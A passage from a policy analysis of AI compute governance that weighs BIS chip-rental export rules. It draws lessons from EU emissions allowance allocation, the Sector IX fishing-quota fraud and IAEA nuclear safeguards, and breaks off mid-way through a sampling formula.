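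BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". That is a reasonable argument when a supplier ships new chips, because the licence is for exporting a physical product and BIS has long made such licences depend on how the product will be used. The argument is weaker when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer for chips it already owns. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, but all that has happened is that the customer has signed a contract for computing time. A court that took the old guidance seriously might uphold the rule for new shipments but not for chips the data centre already owns.

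The bill doesn't settle whether BIS already has the authority, because an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has, to avoid years of litigation. But BIS's published guidance told companies that the service was outside the regulations.

### Past rentals and the 90-day period

BIS also maintains that some renting was already illegal. It reads the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" based in China as covering chips in third countries that mainly served such an entity. National Law Review describes this as a test of whether the restricted company accounts for 50% of the data centre's use. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

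The old test and the new threshold can give opposite results. If a data centre has 4,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to a Chinese company, the customer uses only 25% of them, but its 15.8 million TPP is over the new threshold. If the data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents out 600, the customer is the main user, but its 9.5 million TPP is under the threshold. The operator in the second case might conclude from the new rule that it is safe and still be in breach of the old one as BIS now interprets it.

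BIS's reading is most plausible when a cloud company bought chips that one Chinese customer had already agreed to rent in full, because in ordinary English those chips were "for" that customer. It is much less plausible when the company bought chips for the general market and later found that Chinese customers were renting most of them. In both cases, punishing a company that had relied on BIS's own guidance would be hard to defend.

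Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

The claim about past rentals could undermine this grace period. To get a licence, a data centre has to tell BIS about its Chinese customer, and BIS might then treat the earlier rentals as violations. Suppose the business is worth 10 a year and the operator fears a 20% chance of a penalty of 100. The expected penalty from applying is 20, so the operator may prefer to end the contract quietly or to carry on without a licence and hope nobody notices. BIS would learn more if it promised not to punish companies for past rentals they disclosed in full, perhaps excluding companies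 that had lied to it.

### Is the cost worth it?

Suppliers and data centres will immediately have to trace ownership, renegotiate contracts and keep records on companies they don't deal with directly, because the comment period doesn't delay the rule. Some legitimate customers will wait for licences, and some may choose a supplier that asks fewer questions. BIS has limited the burden with the threshold, the exception for recommender systems and the exemption from the five-country licence for American-owned recipients. That last exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in South-East Asia, which local governments may resent when BIS asks them for help.

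Heim and colleagues judged thorough customer checks feasible for a few customers renting tens of thousands of chips, but this rule starts at a few hundred chips. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach a fixed threshold, so it will cover more customers. A cloud company with five such customers could commission a proper investigation of who owns each one, but a company with several hundred would probably have to rely on forms the customers fill in themselves.

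## Emission allowances distributed by European governments

BIS never enforced its limits on how many chips each country could buy, so nobody knows how national governments would have behaved if BIS had let them distribute those quotas. But from 2005, European governments divided national quotas of carbon dioxide emission rights among the power stations and factories in their countries, and the results are public for some 10,000 sites.

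The European Union's Emissions Trading System requires large industrial plants to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit in a year. A company with spare allowances can sell them to one that has too few. The first phase, from 2005 to 2007, was a trial.

### A plan from each government

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 29 March 2012* (2012) sets out the rules for the early phases. Each government wrote a national allocation plan, which stated how many allowances it would issue in total and how many each installation would get. In the first phase, it had to give away at least 95% of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then had three months to reject the plan or any part of it. Among other things, the total had to fit the country's target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and could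 not exceed what installations were likely to need.

Governments had to know each installation's past emissions to judge how many allowances it needed, but no one had collected those figures. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, describe how governments hurriedly gathered the data from companies, mostly through voluntary submissions, and checked it less than anyone would have liked. A company that reported higher past emissions could expect more free allowances, so it had a reason to choose the higher figure when in doubt. However, officials did compare the submissions with other data, and companies did not want their competitors to exaggerate.

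The Commission made governments remove 290 million allowances from the first plans, roughly 4% of what they had proposed for the three years.

### Why a government would be generous

Suppose two countries each have companies that would emit 100 tonnes without the scheme, and that cutting a tonne costs €10 everywhere. Each tonne cut is worth €6 to each country, or €12 in all, so the cuts are worth making. A strict government issues 90 allowances and a generous one issues 100. As long as the two countries issue fewer than 200 allowances in total, each allowance sells for €10, the cost of cutting a tonne instead.

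| | Tonnes cut | Price of an allowance | Net gain to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 20 | €10 | €20 each |
| One strict, one generous | 10 | €10 | Generous country gains €60, strict country loses €40 |
| Both generous | 0 | €0 | Nothing |

Each government does better by handing out allowances generously, whatever the other does. But if both are generous, allowances become worthless, nobody cuts emissions, and each country misses out on a €20 gain. The incentive to be generous grows with the number of countries. If the same €12 benefit were spread evenly over 25 countries, a strict government's companies would pay €100 for cuts worth less than €5 to their own country.

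The Commission's review was supposed to prevent this, but the Commission knew less about Polish steelworks than the Polish government did, and the government got much of its information from the steelworks themselves.

### The surplus of 2005

In May 2006 the Commission published verified emissions for 2005, the first year of trading. Ellerman and Buchner compared them with the allowances installations had received.

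| | Allowances (million) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 countries | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | 3.9% surplus |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 4.2% surplus |
| Poland (partly estimated) | 235.6 | 205.4 | 12.8% surplus |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | 17.7% shortage |
| Estonia | 16.7 | 12.6 | 24.6% surplus |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 51.1% surplus |

The overall surplus was 81.3 million allowances. Governments were also holding back about 85 million a year for new plants, auctions and other purposes, and most of these would reach the market before the end of 2007.

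Contrary to the two-country example, Britain's government issued far fewer allowances than its companies turned out to need, although unexpectedly expensive gas may account for some of the shortage. Governments also treated sectors differently. Across the EU, power and heat producers were about 3% short, while steel, paper and ceramics makers each had surpluses of more than 15%. Ellerman and Buchner say the generosity to industry was arguably deliberate.

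Traders learned about the surplus in stages. On Monday 24 April 2006 an allowance closed at €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their emissions were 7% and 15% below their allocations, and the price fell by about 10%. Similar news followed from France and part of Belgium, and Spain's shortage proved smaller than expected. By Friday the price was €13.35. A company that had spent €20 a tonne on cutting 10,000 tonnes, planning to sell the spare allowances, would have made €92,000 by selling on Monday. By selling on Friday it would have lost €66,500, even if its government had been honest and its own records accurate.

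The price stayed near €15 until late September and then fell again. In early 2007 it dropped almost to zero, because companies generally couldn't carry first-phase allowances over into 2008 and there were clearly more than enough to last until then.

### Spare allowances or real cuts?

A surplus doesn't prove that governments issued too many allowances, because the published figures don't show what caused it. If a plant receives 100 allowances and emits 90 tonnes, it may have cut its emissions by 10 tonnes to sell the spare allowances, which was the purpose of the scheme. It may also have produced less in a bad year, or never have needed more than 90 allowances.

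Ellerman and Buchner therefore use the term over-allocation only for allowances beyond what a country would have emitted without the scheme. To look for it, they divided each country's net surplus by the total surplus of the installations that had one. In Germany, some installations had 46.2 million allowances to spare and others were 25.3 million short, leaving a net surplus of 20.9 million and a ratio of 0.45. Among the Polish installations with complete data, some had 28.6 million to spare and others were only about half a million short, for a ratio of 0.98. When almost every plant in a country has allowances left over, clever managers or bad luck at particular plants are unlikely to explain the surplus.

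Countries with a ratio above 0.6 received 29% of all allowances and used about 24%. The difference, about 100 million allowances or 5% of the total, is Ellerman and Buchner's upper estimate of over-allocation. This estimate can exceed the EU's overall surplus because countries such as Britain emitted more than their allowances covered.

One estimate of the real cuts starts from the companies' reported past emissions of 2,078 million tonnes, treated as the level for 2002. After allowing for economic growth and a gradual fall in emissions per unit of output, it puts the same installations' 2005 emissions without the scheme at 2,150 million tonnes. Actual emissions were 144 million tonnes lower.

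But that calculation relies on figures that companies had reason to inflate. If a company overstates its past emissions by 10 tonnes and its government believes it, the company gets 10 spare allowances and later seems to have cut 10 tonnes. Exaggeration therefore increases both over-allocation and apparent cuts. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that past emissions would have to be overstated by 6.4% on average, and by 12% in Eastern Europe, for the cuts to disappear. They thought this unlikely but had no independent data to rule it out. Their final range for real cuts was 50 to 200 million tonnes, and they called a figure of about half the 144 million reasonable but arbitrary.

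Later studies did not change the broad conclusion. The 2008 version of Ellerman and Buchner's *Over-allocation or abatement?* added data for 2006 and found emissions about 3% below allocations across 2005 and 2006. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009) used a different statistical method on all three years and also found both over-allocation and real cuts in emissions. In some cases it found too few allowances, or higher emissions than expected without the scheme.

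### Who had the power to set the total

The Commission was much stricter about the plans for 2008 to 2012, which it could by then compare with verified emissions. Poland submitted its plan in June 2006 without the tables of past emissions or a final list of installations. In August the Commission gave it ten working days to answer questions, and Poland replied at the end of December.

In March 2007 the Commission accepted Poland's plan on condition that Poland cut its annual total from 284.6 million allowances to 208.5 million, a reduction of 26.7%. It cut the Czech total by 14.8% on the same day (European Commission, 2007), and in May it cut Estonia's by 47.8%, from 24.4 million to 12.7 million (European Commission, 2007). Poland had asked for about 39% more than its installations emitted in 2005, and Estonia had asked for nearly twice what its own installations emitted that year. The range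 of installations covered changed a little between phases and both economies were growing, but neither is nearly enough to explain Estonia's request.

Both countries sued the Commission. Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia, which each had an overall national surplus in 2005, supported Poland, while Britain supported the Commission. On 23 September 2009 the Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled both decisions. It held that the Commission could check a plan against the criteria and reject it, but that each government was entitled to choose its own total. The court found that the Commission had exceeded its powers by replacing Poland's data with its own figures and by setting a maximum itself. The price of allowances fell after the rulings, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Annuls Commission's Decision on Poland and Estonia NAPs*, so the dispute also reduced the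 value of allowances held by companies in all the other countries.

The Commission appealed and lost in March 2012. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Curtea confirmă că, atunci când a impus un plafon de cote* (2012), a press release in Romanian, explains that differences in data and method were part of the freedom the law left to governments. When the Commission rejected a plan, it could still say which changes it would accept, as long as it didn't impose a binding maximum.

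In practice, Poland and Estonia gained almost no extra allowances. The Commission rejected both countries' plans again in December 2009, mainly because the totals were too high. Poland then submitted a new plan with the same 208.5 million allowances a year it had challenged in court, according to a Commission statement carried by EUbusiness, and the Commission raised no objection. The Commission rejected another Estonian plan in April 2011 and approved one that December after Estonia lowered its total. The Baltic Times reports that Estonia ended up with 13 million allowances a year instead of 12.7 million.

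The Commission's power to keep rejecting requests was therefore nearly as useful to it as the power to set the number of allowances. The recession of 2008 and 2009 probably helped by reducing industry's need for allowances, and so did Polish companies' wish for the uncertainty to end. The verified emissions must have helped too, since a government can't easily defend a request for twice what its plants emit.

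Companies that disliked their share had to take it up with their own government. edie's *Court rejects cement producer complaints* reports that cement makers tried to challenge the Commission's decision on Poland. The court refused to hear their case because Poland still decided how many allowances each installation received.

### One cap from 2013

When Poland and Estonia won in court, EU governments had already agreed to give up the power the two countries were defending. The European Commission (2009) pointed out the day after the judgments that a reform agreed the previous December had changed how the EU would set the cap from 2013.

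Since then the whole EU has had one cap. The reform started from the average annual total for 2008 to 2012 and reduced it by 1.74% of that amount each year, counting from the middle of the period. The 2013 cap was therefore about 5.2% below the average, before adjustments for newly covered industries. Later reforms increased the yearly reduction. The 2008 to 2012 average was based on the national plans as the Commission had approved them, so an extra 76 million Polish allowances a year could have raised the cap long after the plans ended.

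Most power companies now must buy their allowances at auction. Other industries still get some free, under EU-wide formulas that use benchmarks based on the most efficient plants making each product. If the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, a factory with a past output of 1 million tonnes starts from 800,000 allowances, even if it emits 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Poland complained that the benchmarks discriminated against plants burning coal, and lost in March 2013, according to Agence Europe's *Poland unsuccessful on allocation of free emissions quotas in 2013* (2013).

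National authorities still gather the data for these formulas, and the Commission checks the results. The authorities also issue permits, approve each installation's method of measuring emissions and receive its annual report. A company that hands over too few allowances owes a fine of €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of emissions not covered, and must still make up the shortfall.

### Why checking stayed national

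The EU stopped letting governments set the total number of allowances but left them to do most of the checking of emissions. Governments could have been tempted to cheat on both tasks. At €29 an allowance, a plant that hides 1,000 tonnes of emissions saves €29,000, and a lenient government could let its companies hide emissions as easily as it could give them extra allowances.

An accredited outside verifier checks each plant's emissions report, but the plant hires and pays the verifier, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. The evidence is harder to falsify, though, because an inspector can compare a power station's report with its coal supplier's invoices. Burning 100,000 tonnes of coal emits roughly 240,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Allocation plans, by contrast, depended on forecasts, and an official who predicted strong growth in the steel industry could be too generous without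 writing anything false. In Kessler's terms, the emissions report is fairly hard information and the forecast is soft.

The 2005 reports at least show that national authorities would pass on embarrassing figures, which revealed how generous their own governments had been with allowances and halved the allowance price within a week. The reports' accuracy is less certain, because Ellerman and Buchner took the verified emissions as given and nobody repeated a random sample of the measurements, the way the engineers in Gujarat did.

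### How carbon differs from compute

Emissions are a by-product, and a steelmaker would gladly make steel without emitting carbon dioxide if that cost no more. A research group wants the computing itself, so a tighter compute quota takes away something it values, and it can't buy equipment that would let it train the same model without chips.

A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same harm to the climate whoever emits it, so the EU can let a Polish factory sell its allowances to a British power station without asking what either one makes. Reselling lowers the cost of the scheme, but grants and export licences often treat the resale of chips or chip-hours as forbidden diversion. A regulator of compute would have to check who used the chips and for what.

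Over-allocation also works differently when the quota comes with real machines. A government can create extra emission allowances for free, but if a ministry awards 2 million chip-hours on a machine that can supply only 1 million, users will have to queue and will complain. National limits on buying chips are more like Europe's allowances, because they too are only permissions. If several countries each set their own limit, each would have the same reason to be generous to its own companies, and the others might not find out until the chips were running.

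## Fishing quota held by groups of boats in New England

In New England, groups of fishing-boat owners receive a share of the permitted catch, divide it among themselves and report their catch to the government. The owners use the quota they allocate, whereas European governments mostly didn't run the plants that used the emission allowances they handed out. The nearest equivalent to these groups in computing is a research consortium that divides up its share of a machine, and an industry could hold a quota of chips in the same way. One of the fishing groups failed so badly that court and agency records describe its inner workings in unusual detail.

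### How a sector works

The groups, called sectors, have operated in their present form since 2010. Their members catch groundfish, such as cod, haddock and flounder, which live near the seabed. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), limits the catch and approves each sector's rules. Joining is voluntary, and owners who stay out can fish in a "common pool". But NEFS 11's *Operations Plan and Agreement* (2025), a current example of a sector's rules, commits members for a whole fishing year, from May to April.

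Each permit carries a percentage of the catch for each stock of fish, based on past catches, and a sector's quota is the sum of its members' percentages. Suppose a sector's three members hold 2%, 3% and 5% of the cod, and NMFS allows the commercial fleet 1,000 tonnes. The sector gets 100 tonnes, and the member with 2% can catch 20 tonnes or lease them to someone else. Sectors also trade quota with one another. If a sector catches more than its quota, NMFS subtracts the excess from its quota for the following year.

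Northeast Fishery Sector IX's *Sector Operations Plan and Agreement* (2013) sets out how one group planned to enforce its own rules. Members send their catch records to a manager, who files the sector's weekly reports and can hold back part of each member's quota as a reserve against overfishing. The manager also decides whether a member has broken the agreement and what the member owes. A five-person enforcement committee hears appeals. The board appoints both the manager and the committee.

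The agreement also warns members that they may each be jointly liable for fines, penalties and forfeitures if the sector exceeds its quota. The owner of one small boat could therefore have to pay for fish that another member caught.

### Why joint liability might work

Suppose ten equal owners split a fine of 100 whenever the agency finds that one of them has hidden part of his catch, and it finds 30% of such cases. The cheat gains 40 and expects to pay only 3, while the other nine expect to pay 27 between them, so they have good reason to stop him. They work from the same docks, so they can probably also monitor his landings at a lower cost than a government inspector can.

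Joint liability gives members a reason to prevent cheating, but it has two difficulties even in a group of equals. Each owner would rather leave the watching to the others. And unless the agency charges less for offences that the group reports itself, members have a reason to conceal the cheating once the cheat has sold the fish, because reporting him brings a certain fine of 100, while silence brings only a 30% chance of one.

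The arrangement works much worse if one owner holds 90% of the quota and pays 90% of the fine. He expects to pay 27, which is still less than his gain of 40. The others expect to lose only 3 between them, so they have little reason to watch him, and if he controls the board, they can't do much about what they see.

A sector must have at least three members with no ownership interest in one another. Sector IX met this requirement by naming three separate companies. But the requirement only sets a minimum number of independent owners, so one of them can still hold most of the boats.

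### One man on every side of the record

Carlos Rafael of New Bedford, Massachusetts, owned 32 fishing vessels and 44 permits through separate companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Owner of One of the Nation’s Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses Sentenced*. He was president of Sector IX and sat on its board. The sector had 60 permits in 2017 and expected 22 of them to be used for groundfish that year. Rafael owned about 20 of the 22 active boats, according to Sackton (2017), in *NMFS Shuts Down Carlos Rafael’s Sector IX*.

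His daughter had managed the sector since 2011, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Multispecies Fishery* (2017), the rule that eventually shut the sector down. NMFS didn't accuse her in the rule of taking part in the fraud. But to do her job properly, she would have had to investigate her own father and report him to the government.

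The government had a check that didn't depend on the sector. After each trip the captain reports the species and weight of the catch under penalty of perjury, the dealer who buys the fish files a separate weekly report, and NOAA compares the two. *Affidavit of Special Agent Ronald Mullet in Support of Criminal Complaint*, by an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agent, explains that captain and dealer must collude to keep up a fraud, which is easier when one person owns both businesses. The rules allowed such joint ownership, and Rafael owned the dealer, Carlos Seafood. He could tell his own staff what to write, whereas a dishonest user in the earlier model had to bribe the intermediary to stay silent.

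When his boats caught more of a scarce species than his quota allowed, the company reported the fish as haddock or another species for which he had plenty of quota. An honest owner would have had to lease more quota from another sector. Quota for dabs, a kind of flounder, leased for about $1 a pound, so reporting 10,000 pounds of dabs as haddock saved about $10,000.

Accurate records did exist. Rafael sold much of the fish for cash to a wholesaler in New York, and the shipping documents listed the true species and weights. The wholesaler paid by the pound for each species, so he presumably wouldn't have accepted documents that listed sole as haddock. He and Rafael needed accurate records because their interests were opposed, unlike those of the boat and the dealer.

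### How the tax authorities found out

The investigation described in Mullett's affidavit began with a January 2015 newspaper article reporting that Rafael wanted to sell his business. In May an undercover IRS agent called to ask about buying it. Rafael then met agents posing as a broker and two Russian criminals, and asked for $175 million. His accounts showed assets of about $21 million, so they asked him to justify the price. He took a ledger marked "Cash" from his desk and told them, "We are profitable. You will not see it on paper."

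Rafael revealed the scheme himself because he wanted a buyer to pay for his hidden profits. NMFS investigators helped interpret what he said, but neither the agency's comparison of reports nor anyone in the sector had exposed the scheme. Rafael had been convicted in 2000 of making false statements on landing slips, yet he was still able to become president of a group whose main job was to report landings accurately.

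In March 2017 he pleaded guilty to all 28 charges, including falsely labelling fish, evading taxes and smuggling cash. He had misreported 782,812 pounds of fish, or about 355 tonnes, between 2012 and January 2016. In September a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $200,000 and ordered him to repay $108,929 to the Treasury.

Prosecutors also wanted 13 of Rafael's boats and their permits, worth at least $27 million after debts, although he owned only a half share in most of them. In *United States v. Rafael* (2017), a federal district judge in Massachusetts agreed that Congress required full forfeiture, but only as far as the constitutional ban on excessive fines allowed. The judge set that limit at roughly ten times the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines, so Rafael had to give up his interest in four boats and 34 permits, worth about $2.26 million. A regulator that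 catches few offenders can't always compensate with very large penalties, because a court may reduce them.

The judge found that the harm extended to the whole New England fishery. False reports made it harder for regulators to set the right quotas. They also let Rafael keep fishing cheaply while honest competitors paid for quota or went out of business.

### Shutting down the whole group

In April 2017, four weeks after Rafael pleaded guilty, NMFS provisionally approved Sector IX's plan for another two years because it wanted to wait for his sentence. In May the sector told the agency that it had removed Rafael from its board, brought in new directors and stopped members from using Carlos Seafood as their main buyer.

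By late October, the sector hadn't told NMFS of any investigation, fine or suspension, and hadn't estimated how much fish its members had caught beyond their quota. The theory of joint liability would predict this behaviour from a group once the offence is in the past, because an honest estimate would have reduced the members' own quota for the next year. The new directors may also have known little about what had happened.

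On 20 November NMFS withdrew its approval of the sector's plan. The agency gave no warning because members could have used the time to catch or lease out as much quota as possible. Boats already at sea had to return to port, and members couldn't fish for groundfish in another sector or the common pool for the rest of the fishing year.

The order stopped 22 active boats and affected 85 fishermen, according to The Maritime Executive's *NOAA Shutters Entire Fleet Sector for Overfishing*. An article carried by Saving Seafood (2017) said it also affected more than 300 people ashore who supplied things like ice, fuel and nets. In SeafoodSource's *Groundfish landings nosedive in New Bedford*, the city's mayor put the cost to the port at up to $500,000 a day, though he was also arguing for the boats to return to work. The court had not convicted any of these people. A funder that closed a whole consortium's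 computing account because of one member would face the same complaint, that it was punishing people for what someone else did.

Some commenters suggested letting the boats fish with a monitor on every trip. NMFS didn't do this because it believed that the sector might already have caught more than its true quota for 2017. Monitored fishing would have protected the innocent crews and made new fraud much harder, but accurate reports of further catches wouldn't have corrected any earlier excess.

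In WBUR's *Fishing Group Led By New Bedford's 'Codfather' Is Shut Down* (2017), the agency's regional administrator said the sector had exceeded its quotas of cod, yellowtail flounder and witch flounder by "perhaps as much as a whole year's quota". NMFS later calculated the excess by reworking each year's quota as if it had known about the hidden fish at the time. For scale, the table compares the results, published in the Federal Register (2018), with the 2018 quota of Sector VII, which had by then taken in nearly all of Sector IX's permits.

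| Stock | Excess at the end of fishing year 2016 (pounds) | Sector VII's 2018 quota (pounds) | Excess as a share of that quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witch flounder | 218,682 | 171,000 | 128% |
| American plaice (dabs) | 115,789 | 335,000 | 35% |
| Yellowtail flounder, Cape Cod and Gulf of Maine | 23,229 | 93,000 | 25% |
| Cod, western Georges Bank | 14,582 | 273,000 | 5% |

Quotas change from year to year, so the percentages are only a guide. They suggest the administrator was right about witch flounder but much too pessimistic about cod.

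Because the shutdown kept the boats tied up, the sector left quota unused, which offset most of this excess catch. By the end of the 2017 fishing year, the only remaining excess was 72,224 pounds of witch flounder. Members who had done nothing wrong therefore helped make up for Rafael's excess catch by not fishing.

### The same permits in another group

For 2018, 55 of Sector IX's 60 permits moved to Sector VII. None of Sector VII's boats from the previous year stayed, so Sector VII was now largely the old Sector IX under a different number. Sector IX kept three permits and became a "lease-only" sector, which could trade quota but was not allowed to fish.

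This left Sector IX owing witch flounder, while its three remaining permits carried no quota for that fish. Sector VII promised to transfer enough quota to cover whatever Sector IX still owed, and NMFS made the promise part of the sector's approved rules. Without such a commitment, members could take their quota to another group and leave responsibility for an offence with a group that had no quota.

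Rafael's boats also had to stay idle until he sold them to an independent buyer. NMFS had reasons to allow the quota to be used again. The two sectors held between 3% and 33% of the quota for each stock, and boats that fish for plentiful haddock also catch scarcer species by accident and need quota for them. Withholding Sector IX's quota had therefore hurt fishermen in other groups who wanted to lease it.

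NOAA settled its remaining claims against Carlos Rafael in August 2019. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Details of the Settlement of the Government’s Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael*, he had to pay just over $3 million, give up the dealer's permit and leave commercial fishing for good. He also had to sell all his boats and federal fishing permits, with NOAA's approval, by the end of 2020, but could keep the proceeds. NOAA says he forfeited two boats in the criminal case, although the court had ordered him to forfeit four.

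The settlement also suspended 17 of his former captains for between 20 and 200 days each, depending on what they had done. Bovens considers this kind of individual judgement the fairest. The settlement came nearly two years after NMFS had stopped the whole group from fishing, so establishing each person's part can take much longer than acting against the group.

### What observers change

Fishery observers travel on some trips and record the catch themselves. Rafael told the undercover agents how he avoided the observers' scrutiny, which suggests that he treated observed trips differently.

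Comparing trips with and without observers can reveal this kind of behaviour across a fleet. Suppose boats make 100 similar trips, 20 of them with an observer. The observed trips average 100 pounds of a scarce flounder, while captains on the other 80 report an average of 40. The reported total is 5,200 pounds. If the observed trips are typical, the boats caught 10,000 pounds, and nearly half the catch is missing from the records.

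But the difference could have arisen without captains lying, because observers may have travelled on the larger boats, or captains may have fished in different places when someone was watching. If they avoided the best flounder grounds on observed trips, then even 10,000 pounds is too low. Analysts who advise the region's fishery council concluded in 2019 that New England groundfish boats behave differently with an observer aboard. When boats do this, an agency can't safely use observed trips to estimate what the rest of the fleet caught.

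NMFS had to rely on such data in Rafael's case. It combined the boats' position records with average catch rates from observed trips to work out which stocks his mislabelled cod and yellowtail flounder came from. If the observed trips were unusual, some of the fish in the table are listed under the wrong stock.

The engineers in Gujarat avoided the problem by arriving unannounced, but a fishing crew knows when an observer is aboard. Compute use is easier to monitor without warning, because an operator can log every job or pick some to inspect after they finish.

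### Groups that kept their members honest

Defenders of group quotas can cite the cooperatives that fish for Pacific whiting off the west coast of the United States. The best known began in 1997, when the four companies that ran the fishery's factory ships agreed to divide their share of the catch by contract instead of racing for it.

Each of these companies had few partners to monitor, and observers on every ship recorded the catch, so no company had to rely on a rival's figures. A company that exceeded its share owed penalties under the contract, which gave the others a direct reason to enforce it. Sector IX also had contractual penalties, but the people who could impose them were appointed by a board that Rafael led.

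The whiting cooperatives don't show which of these features matters most, since they had all of them. They could also afford observers more easily. If an observer costs $700 a day, that is 1% of revenue for a ship that earns $70,000 a day and 14% for a boat that earns $5,000. Full observation that is cheap for a few large operators may therefore ruin many small ones. A group of three companies with enormous data centres would be more like the whiting fleet, while a group of a few hundred laboratories would be more like the New England fleet.

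### Monitoring since Sector IX

The New England council responded to doubts about catch reports by considering monitors on every commercial groundfish trip. Saving Seafood reported that several industry groups objected in September 2020, partly because of the cost. One was the Northeast Seafood Coalition, the umbrella body for a dozen sectors. Rafael sat on the coalition's board until 2016, according to Saving Seafood's *Despite guilty plea, Carlos Rafael continues to fish* (2017).

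NMFS approved a version of the plan in 2022. The target is to monitor every sector trip for four years, as long as federal money covers the cost, and boat owners can use cameras instead of human monitors. If the money runs short, the target can fall to 40% of trips, and captains will again know which of their trips are unmonitored. Sectors still choose their members. NEFS 11's agreement, which covers fishing until April 2027, describes the group as "self-selecting".

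## Nuclear inspections through states, and proposed limits on compute by treaty

Sector IX kept the records of its own catch, and tax investigators uncovered the fraud rather than the fisheries agency. Nuclear inspectors also rely on an intermediary's records. Each state without nuclear weapons keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks them. The state is an intermediary between the IAEA and the companies that run the plants. The inspectors' problem is harder because the state itself may want a bomb. Several groups have proposed treaties that would limit AI compute through similar inspections.

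### Checking a state's accounts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they accept the Agency's checks, known as safeguards. The basic check compares a plant's records with the material it holds. If a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors can find only 540, someone has to explain whether the missing 10 kilograms are due to measurement error or theft.

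The Agency also collects evidence directly, without going through the state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals. An inspector who finds a seal unbroken knows that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, so she needn't measure its contents again.

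In the European Union, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) also sends its own inspectors into plants and passes the accounts to the IAEA. Until 1992 the two bodies largely duplicated each other's work. At some plants Euratom's inspectors did the inspecting while the IAEA's watched, and at others they worked in joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, in *Safeguards in the European Union*, estimate that the two bodies took more than 600 samples for laboratory analysis in 1990, when about half as many would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system.

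### One job, one person

In April 1992 the heads of the two inspectorates signed the New Partnership Approach. Under its main principle, "one job, one person", either inspectorate could send someone to do a task that needed one inspector, and the other would not send a second to watch. At an ordinary reactor, for example, one inspector from either inspectorate could carry out each of the three interim inspections between yearly stocktakings. The inspectorates also agreed to share laboratories, equipment and training.

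The table shows how many days of inspectors' time the Agency spent each year before and after the change.

| | Before (person-days a year) | After (person-days a year) |
|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| A plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel | About 650 | 330 |
| Another mixed-fuel plant | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later |
| All the Euratom states concerned | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

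The partnership was not the only reason for the saving, since two large plants had shut down and the first mixed-fuel plant was not fully operating. Thorstensen and Chitumbo worked for the Agency's safeguards department, and their figures measure inspection effort, not how much diversion the inspectors would have caught. Still, the fall at the German plant is too large to be explained by minor adjustments. The Agency used some of the time it saved for inspections in the new states of the former Soviet Union.

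Hans Blix, the Agency's director general, told its governing board in June 1992 that its members would accept a genuine partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The Agency had to have all the necessary information and reach its own conclusions. In practice, the Agency's independence depended on details such as who handled the cameras. Euratom's inspectors could install and remove them, but the cameras were sealed, and a device on each showed where it had been. Staff from both bodies reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

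The Agency thus saved labour while still observing the plants itself. In the earlier model, a principal that keeps monitoring can manage with a much less candid intermediary. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the approach could work elsewhere if the partner had the necessary technical ability. Euratom had more than 30 years of experience, its own laboratories and permanent inspectors at some plants, which most countries would find hard to match.

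### What Iraq didn't declare

Iraq signed the NPT at the outset and accepted safeguards on all its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been pursuing a bomb by several routes, at both declared and undeclared sites. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, writes that Iraq might have produced a weapon in late 1993 if nobody had discovered the program.

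Better bookkeeping would not have solved this, because even a check with a 95% chance of detecting that material is missing from a declared store cannot find a store that was never in the books. The work at declared sites also suggests that an inspector can visit the right place and still look in the wrong rooms. An IAEA article on reforming safeguards discussed routine access beyond the agreed "strategic points" in a plant, at short notice or without notice.

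In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors wider access so that they can look for undeclared material, and it lets them interview the people who run a site. According to the IAEA, the two agreements together allow it to draw conclusions about whether declared material is still where it should be and whether the state has any undeclared material or activities.

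Wider rights of inspection still depend on the state letting inspectors in. The Agency began checking North Korea's accounts in 1992 and soon had reason to doubt them. It asked for a special inspection, partly because of intelligence from other governments, but North Korea refused. North Korea later left the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An IAEA booklet on safeguards lists the lack of enforcement powers among the Agency's limitations.

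### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't measure every item in a large store, so they take a random sample. The IAEA works out its size with this formula:

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

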